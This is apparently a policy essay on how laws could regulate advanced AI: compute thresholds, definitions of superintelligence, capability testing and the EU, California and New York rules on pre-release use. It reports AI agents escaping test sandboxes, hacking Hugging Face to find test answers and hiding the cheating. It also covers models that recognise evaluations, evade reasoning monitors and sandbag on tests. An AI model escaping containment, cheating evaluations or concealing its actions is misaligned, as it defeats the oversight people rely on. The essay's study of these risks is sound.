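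They would still make AI companies disclose more about their models, and they don't approve of every rule based on use. A law that labels all of hiring "high-risk", as the EU's does, may cover both a program that rejects candidates and one that merely turns scanned letters into text. The EU Act exempts some minor tasks, which reduces this problem. According to the law review site Jotwell, their argument applies only to safety laws they consider overly aggressive, not to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

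Responding to the Sanders–Casar bill, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argued that the benefits of advanced AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that China would not stop just because the United States did. ITIF wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside the development of more capable systems, with more support from Congress. This is a good argument against a ban but a much weaker one against milder special rules like the EU's, which do not stop development.

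Some opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill still support special rules. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-time sceptic of language models, rejects a permanent ban by one country but wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause of several years may be necessary.

### How the argument for regulating uses changed in 2026

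In May 2026, the journalist Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. He thinks AI can acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers do not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as preventing companies from selling some products.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They conceded that their argument about slow adoption does not apply to attackers, since a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a factory. They gave three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, it restricts people not directly responsible for them, or it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these signs a measure has, the stronger its justification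 must be.

The Sanders–Casar bill clearly has the first sign but not the last, since it would have to pass Congress like any other law. Whether it restricts the wrong people depends on the danger. A developer is only indirectly responsible if terrorists misuse its model, but nobody is more responsible than the developer if the model escapes human control. The test therefore works better against rules on misuse than against rules on loss of control.

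Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would last. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main methods for building AI are public, and freely available models are only months behind the best. They point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software and had to give up, and that encryption then made online banking possible. Advanced chips are a better bottleneck than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but only until a model's weights are public.

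They admit that governments have not invested much in resilience. They blame slow American policymaking, which makes sudden action against a few companies look easier. A supporter of separate rules could reasonably answer that a plan that depends on better government is not obviously more practical than licensing a handful of companies.

A more basic dispute is whether AI will remain a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with professional teams, so the first prediction had not failed but looked much less likely to hold. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong". It still suggests that the policies Narayanan and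 Kapoor favour may be right, because a country facing adversaries with dangerous AI cannot safely slow down its own defences.

Narayanan has since allowed for an important exception to his own framework. In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In a note that September, he denied that Anthropic's figures on automated research showed that superintelligence was near, but warned that people could lose control if AI ran the whole cycle of building its successors by itself. He described that closed loop as arguably a "more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

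Narayanan, one of the leading advocates of regulating uses, now accepts that the strongest case for an exception concerns laboratory research. This departs from regulating uses because a rule against the closed loop would govern how a company does research, possibly before it had anything to sell. Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom has a similar target, although Narayanan did not endorse criminal penalties or propose a statute.

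### Should one regime cover all AI?

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that the risks come from AI as a technology, so the law should oversee its research and development, not just its applications. They do not want a regime reserved for strong AI.

Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers asked a Meta language model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. They then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and it gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. The model had cost an estimated $5 million to train. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but argue that even a leading company could not keep control of what its model did once other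 people had it.

A rule on uses would apply to the person who asked for the virus, but perhaps too late. It would also be hard to apply to abilities that nobody planned. Developers trained ChatGPT to work with language, for example, and users later discovered that it could play chess. Arbel and colleagues add that these systems are hard to understand internally, can be copied cheaply, and increasingly act on their own. Because the harms and benefits are uncertain, they favour caution and oversight before harm occurs, along with lawsuits and international agreements.

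They consider discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy alongside unemployment, threats to democracy and, at worst, human extinction. This avoids setting present harms against future ones. It also means a narrow system that designs viruses would not escape oversight.

Supporters of separate rules can accept much of this and still want two sets of duties. Surprising abilities, obscure workings and independent action are typical of large general-purpose models, but not of the simple formulas that score loans or predict crime, which an auditor can often read line by line. Uncertainty about what a model will be able to do is a much weaker reason to oversee the development of a formula with ten inputs.

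A single statute could still cover both weak and strong AI, as the EU's does, if it set different duties for each. New Mexico's HB 60 would have imposed the same duties on both. Arbel and colleagues give good reason to apply the stricter rules to dangerous narrow systems, but little reason to extend them to every spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants.

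## Whether a statute can tell strong AI from weak AI

A judge would easily classify a formula that ranks loan applicants as narrow AI. Chatbots, agents and large scientific models are much harder to classify. Lawmakers have tried to distinguish strong AI from weak AI by describing strong AI in words, measuring training compute, and testing what the finished system can do.

### Definitions in words

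The U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill that never became law, proposed definitions of both kinds of AI. It described narrow AI as a system for "specific application areas" such as translation, strategy games, self-driving cars and image recognition. It described general AI as a "notional future" system that behaved at least as intelligently as a person "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The word "notional" seemed reasonable at the time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that most analysts thought general AI was unlikely for decades.

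Today's chatbots fit neither of the bill's definitions. A single model can translate, play games and recognise images, so it has no specific application area, but few people would say it has the emotional and social range of an adult. It is also on sale, so it cannot be notional. This gap would have done little harm, because the bill would only have created a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce, and the committee could have rewritten the definitions.

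Vague wording is also fairly harmless in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it works effectively by itself for long stretches towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, and it could "potentially" change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". A criminal court would struggle with "potentially" and "plausibly", but the bill has no penalty for building a superintelligence. The Department of Energy would use the definition to advise Congress on how close developers were to building one and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. The duty to join the department's testing programme depends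 instead on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and a developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

The wording of the Sanders–Casar bill matters far more, because the bill would ban whatever it defines as superintelligence. The summary Sanders and Casar released when they announced the bill covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An AI that matches people at most mental work is a general AI, so this wording would have banned general AI as superintelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that Greg Brockman thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

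The definition was narrower by the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and according to Stan it must do so in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody could safely run an experiment to prove that a system has this ability.

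### Do models on sale already match people?

The current evidence is mixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

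Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasters on the website Metaculus. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points roughly a year earlier.

OpenAI's own research staff get less consistent results. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users. A researcher who failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would not be matching their colleagues, but most adults could not do any of them.

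The answer depends heavily on which humans the law uses for comparison. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the best models on sale very probably "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and the September summary would have covered them. If the standard is a specialist in each field, they match people in some fields and fall short in others. The introduced wording is harder to satisfy because the system has to exceed people in most domains. But a court would still need a list of domains, and no official list exists. It would also have to decide how finely to divide them, such as whether tax law is one domain or each tax is a separate one.

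In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko recommended Google DeepMind's five levels of AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). The levels start with the ability of an unskilled person, and the top level requires a system to outperform everyone. A statute that used these levels would specify which humans to compare the system with, but it would still need a list of tasks to compare them on.

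The Sanders–Casar bill may cover current models anyway, because it separately bans systems with "precursor" traits. Reason quotes the introduced text, which bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of six listed traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to do both, so by their account the leading models already qualify. A ban on possession would also go further than a pause on new training, because it could apply to a business that had only downloaded a model.

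The traits could even cover narrow AI. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among them, and Pluribus, a 2019 program that only plays poker, beat professionals partly by bluffing. A court should not have to find a way to exempt a poker program, though it probably would.

### Defining superintelligence by its power over the state

Alex Sobel's bill avoids comparisons with human intelligence. ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told Parliament superintelligent AI could improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, but the definition requires none of these abilities. A narrow program that could spread by itself and disable police communications might qualify even if it could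 do nothing else.

This is a sensible result if the aim is to prevent harm, since narrow systems can be dangerous too. But it makes "superintelligence" a misleading name for the offence, which would also be hard to prove before the damage happened. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal, which Sobel also supported, with a different definition: systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The hacking program might meet the first of these conditions but not the last, so it could fall under one definition and not the other.

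The draft bill relies on experts to fill some of the gaps. An improvement in a dangerous skill, such as hacking, is "material" if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Ministers could specify test scores that count as evidence of this, but not conclusive evidence. Courts already use a similar approach when they ask what a competent surgeon would have done, although surgeons have had much longer than AI evaluators to agree on what competence means.

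The draft defines automated AI research more precisely than any other term. The definition depends largely on whether a person approved the objectives, designs and methods before each material stage. A company can record who approved what, and an inspector can read the records. The Sanders–Casar bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, according to Reason. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" only on that subject, which would need a definition of this kind.

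### Calculating training compute

A number avoids most of these arguments. For a standard language model, a good estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is about six operations per parameter for every token.

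Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024 are useful examples because the company published the figures. For the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

For the largest, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Threshold | Legal effect | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
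|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³, EU guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | Above | Above |
| 10²⁵, EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | Below | Above |
| 10²⁶, California's SB 53 | Makes the model a "frontier model" | Below | Below |

None of these numbers alone determines which rules apply. The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines exclude a model that exceeds the figure but has only a narrow ability, such as transcribing speech. A provider whose model reaches 10²⁵ must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In California, a developer of a frontier model owes the heaviest duties only if it and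 its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

The larger Llama model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California. Both legislatures chose round numbers that covered roughly as many companies as they wanted to regulate. Nothing changes inside a model at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations that would make one threshold more correct than the other.

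Training compute still has a large practical advantage over definitions in words because a developer can calculate it before training begins, though the calculation can go wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An official who used the total number of parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, well above it. The formula also omits some later training, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the best ones. A statute therefore has to specify what to count, and California's includes later fine-tuning.

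### What compute misses

Compute measures the resources used to train a model, not the model's abilities. As Scher and colleagues point out, better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Whether lawmakers should lower a compute threshold in response depends on its purpose. A law meant to cover a fixed level of dangerous ability must lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient, while a law meant only for the few most capable models may have to raise it, because the leading companies keep using more compute. The legislature should decide which it wants before it chooses a number, and it needs a workable way to change the number later. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect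 only after Congress passed a joint resolution that became law.

Distillation is another problem. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and pass on much of its ability with little additional computation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, each pass through the data would have taken only about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. The smaller model's original training had taken roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴, so the total was still well below 10²⁵. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

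Training compute also does not measure how much computation a model uses after training. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test. When OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation, it scored about 88 per cent. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. A limit on the speed of computation, like the one Aguirre proposed, addresses this later use more directly, but a regulator would have to monitor how companies run their models every day instead of checking each training run once.

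These gaps matter less for a duty to notify the government than for a ban. A company can escape a ban completely by distilling a dangerous model into one below the threshold, but officials notified about larger models will at least know which ones someone might distil.

### Capability tests

The obvious alternative is to test what a system can do. Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profit evaluators such as METR also test some models, often with the developer's cooperation. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy run classified tests, try to defeat a model's safeguards as skilled attackers would, and arrange independent and blind evaluations where feasible.

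The officials who choose the tests would have considerable power. Marcus calls the Sanders–Casar bill naive about the complexities of benchmarking, and warns that it would leave room for authoritarians to "play games with the rules". Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which is mainly meant to gather information, would give officials a lot of discretion, because it counts any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions as a loss-of-control scenario. Read literally, that definition includes a chatbot writing 300 words when someone asks for 200.

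A test can also understate what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, one with the standard software and one with OpenAI's, differ by almost 30 percentage points. If a statute put the line at 90 per cent, the software used in the test would determine which side the model fell on. Customers will presumably use whichever software works better, so regulators should test with the best setup they can find and repeat the test when someone finds a better one.

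The problem is worse if a model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This does not show that the model deliberately failed any tests of its ability, but *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when told to, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on ordinary ones.

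A high score is much better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one, because a model that scores low may have held back or been prompted badly. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by training the model a little further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the abilities without the password. This method requires access to the model's weights, and nobody knows whether it would work on a model that had learned on its own to hide its abilities. Tests are probably least reliable for a superintelligence, the kind of system a ban most depends on them to detect.

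Comparing models with each other is easier than comparing them with humans. Marcus prefers a proposal by Aguirre that would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems "significantly below the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. More capable and autonomous general systems would need approval from an independent authority. Regulators could give the same tests to a new model and to the current leading models, without deciding what counts as human-level. But the permitted level would rise whenever the leading models improved, so it would eventually include systems that are dangerous by today's standards. The proposal also exempts narrow tools regardless of what they do.

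### A protein model as the hard case

ESM3, for example, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, designs proteins but cannot draft a contract or hold a conversation. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one. The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a sixth as many as the smaller Llama model.

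ESM3 is narrow under any reasonable definition in words. It exceeds the EU's 10²³ figure, but it generates proteins rather than language, images or video, so it is probably not a general-purpose model under the guidelines. It is far below the thresholds for systemic risk in Europe, for frontier models in California, and for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. But it is just above the 10²⁴ limit in the MIRI draft treaty. That treaty, the strictest of these proposals, would forbid such a training run unless its technical body granted an exemption.

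The clearest rule for a model like ESM3 was in Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Training ESM3 took more than ten times as many operations as the lower threshold.

EvolutionaryScale was concerned enough about misuse to leave data on certain viruses and toxins out of the published version of its model. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used protein-design software to rewrite the sequences of known toxins and other harmful proteins. The screening programs that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. The researchers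 did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But the study shows that narrow AI can weaken a safeguard that also helps prevent misuse of general AI.

A lower compute threshold would not catch every dangerous narrow system. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues took a program that a small drug company used to avoid toxic molecules and set it to search for them instead. Running on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A capability test could identify such a program, but only if the testers knew chemistry. The usual chatbot tests would not work on this program or on ESM3 because neither answers questions.

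Regulators could instead set rules for each subject, based on what a narrow model might help someone make. They might require biologists to test large protein models, and keep controls on the supply of DNA and chemicals to guard against misuse of models too small for regulators to notice.

### Which errors a law can live with

The harm from wrongly classifying a model depends on the legal consequences. If the EU wrongly presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the provider has to argue otherwise to the Commission and may run some unnecessary tests. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an engineer could spend up to 20 years in prison if a court wrongly classifies a model as a superintelligence.

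Compute is a good enough criterion for the EU's purpose. A duty to notify officials can cover many harmless models with a tolerable burden, and officials can then test the ones that worry them. They also need the power to designate smaller models, because distillation and better training methods will otherwise let dangerous systems stay below the compute threshold. A false alarm from a capability test is also tolerable if it leads to a closer look. A falsely reassuring result is much worse, so a low score should not exempt a large model from further monitoring.

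A criminal ban needs more certainty, because engineers have to know before they start whether their work is legal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits. "Exceeds human performance in most domains" meets that standard poorly, and the ban on precursor traits may cover systems that millions of people already use. Legislators could instead prohibit specific conduct, such as letting AI run a research programme without human approval. They could also require developers to apply to a regulator first, and punish those who go ahead without permission. The regulator would still make mistakes, but a developer could appeal against a refusal before anyone had committed a crime.

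Statutes can separate most narrow AI from general-purpose models well enough to give them different duties. They cannot yet separate general AI from superintelligence as reliably, because there is no agreed example of a superintelligence to test a definition against. A legislature that wants to ban superintelligence will have to set the legal threshold below it and accept that the ban will also stop some systems that would have been safe.

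## Whether the danger begins before a system is released

Even a well-drawn threshold does little good if the duties attached to it begin too late. AI systems can cause harm outside the laboratory before they are released. In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Most product law begins when a company puts something on sale. That works for a toaster, because a prototype that catches fire in the manufacturer's laboratory harms no customers, and the manufacturer has every reason to fix it. For AI, regulating products and leaving research alone may not be enough.

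### The tests that reached outsiders

The OpenAI agents that are the main example in the campaign for the Sanders–Casar bill escaped during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said it had run its models without some of their usual safeguards to measure how good they were at hacking. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to find the test answers. About 700 agents took part in that attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also got into one account on each of four other services.

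The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" and tightened its internal controls, which slowed its research somewhat. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release and has since deactivated. A law that applied only from release would never have covered the prototype.

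The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models got into the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to attack a fictional target and told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

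In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another case affected 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two victims it had managed to contact by the time of its announcement had not noticed anything.

The three Claude models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued. Another suspected it but convinced itself otherwise. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic found this mildly encouraging, but warned that the three incidents were not a controlled experiment.

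Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, in which a pre-release OpenAI model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI then paused the model. In early September MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. By then, Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until it had stronger security, because it thought the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

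All this is good evidence that danger can begin before release in at least one kind of research, but much weaker evidence about other kinds. When a company tests a model's hacking ability, it deliberately asks the model to do something dangerous with its safeguards off. Three university researchers looking for a cheaper way to train small models don't do that, and the incidents are no reason to inspect them.

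### The research exclusions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A university that builds a model only to study how models learn can rely on Article 2(6) indefinitely. A company developing a chatbot for sale can rely on Article 2(8) only until launch.

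Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A firm testing a delivery robot on a public pavement cannot avoid the Act by calling the trial research. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data.

At least one duty can begin before release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Companies plan their largest training runs well in advance, so they will often know this before training ends. The Commission then learns that a very capable model is coming, but the notice does not cover how the company's own staff will use the model before release.

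In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that providers of models with systemic risk must also manage that risk throughout the model's life, including before release. This helps with models on their way to market, but it does not settle how the law treats a model like OpenAI's prototype, which nobody intended to sell.

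### Does the Act cover the escapes?

The Act arguably does not apply, because both companies were testing and Article 2(8) excludes testing. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception fits a planned trial much better than an accident. OpenAI meant its models to stay in a sealed environment, and Anthropic thought its models were in one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market.

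The opposing argument starts with the Act's coverage of systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use". Pistillo argues that a company does this when it gives its staff an AI agent to work with. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, then treats the model inside that system as if it were on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose agent helps build its next product might fail the first condition.

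Pistillo also reads the exclusion for science narrowly. A model that helps with experiments and also answers customers' questions does not have research as its sole purpose.

This argument is strong for an agent that writes code for a company's engineers every day. It is weaker for the summer's incidents, because Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment is arguably outside the Act. The "own use" must also be in the EU, and both companies are American, though the Act can apply in other ways, such as when people in the EU use a system's output. Coverage is easier to argue for any model that was already on sale, since Article 2(8) exempts only work done before that point. OpenAI describes its prototype as pre-release but does not describe GPT-5.6 Sol that way.

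Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green politician who helped negotiate the law, thinks the Act should be enough to regulate the most capable models. If the exclusion proved that broad, he thinks lawmakers would have to update the Act, because the risk begins when the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it.

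The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the two companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a company cannot plan its tests around a rule if the regulator will decide only after an accident whether the rule applies.

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies its own requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

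As of early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission might do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That interpretation would shift attention from the tests to how the companies managed risk, though the companies could still answer that the Act does not apply to research. They might also argue that the incidents they disclosed in July took place before 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

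If the Commission wins, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can do. The Act also allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this doesn't help with a model that was never put on the market.

### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 deals with internal use much more directly. The archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it. Several other duties apply earlier. A large developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The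 framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but goes further in one respect. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's official text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and a contact for officials. This is a registration requirement, not a licence, but it can apply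 before there is a product.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Notice to the Commission if the model will cross the threshold | Framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | The same, plus a disclosure statement |
| Internal use | Disputed | Risk management, with regular summaries to the state | The same |
| Release | Full duties on the model | Public report on the model | The same |
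| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |

According to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the law required a report.

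The difficulty lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Two require death or injury, either from the theft or alteration of a model's weights or from a loss of control. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported any such harm from the Hugging Face break-in.

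The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if it causes no injury. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so a lawyer could argue that they qualify. But the category excludes deception during a test designed to produce deception. OpenAI's test was designed to produce hacking, and the statute does not specify whether the exclusion also covers deception during that kind of test.

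New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use the same four categories. All three laws require developers to consider internal use in advance, but mostly require them to report to the state only after someone has been hurt. That is a strange choice for an early-warning system, because near misses reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt and are often the most useful events for a regulator to learn about.

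Enforcement is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critical policy brief, notes that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public learned what happened in the summer's two main cases largely because the companies disclosed it.

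Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of the most capable models during training and evaluation. A company in OpenAI's position might want all its competitors to bear the costs it now has to bear. The proposal is still sensible, and worries about pre-release testing are difficult to dismiss as scaremongering when the company that ran the tests shares them.

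### When AI speeds up AI research

A model that never escapes can also matter before release if the company uses it to build the next model. The three leading American laboratories have published rather different accounts of how far this has progressed.

If METR is right, progress is fastest at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of help from AI, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since told investors that it has met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

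OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. Their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In 2025 the company said it hoped to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. It says it has met the first goal.

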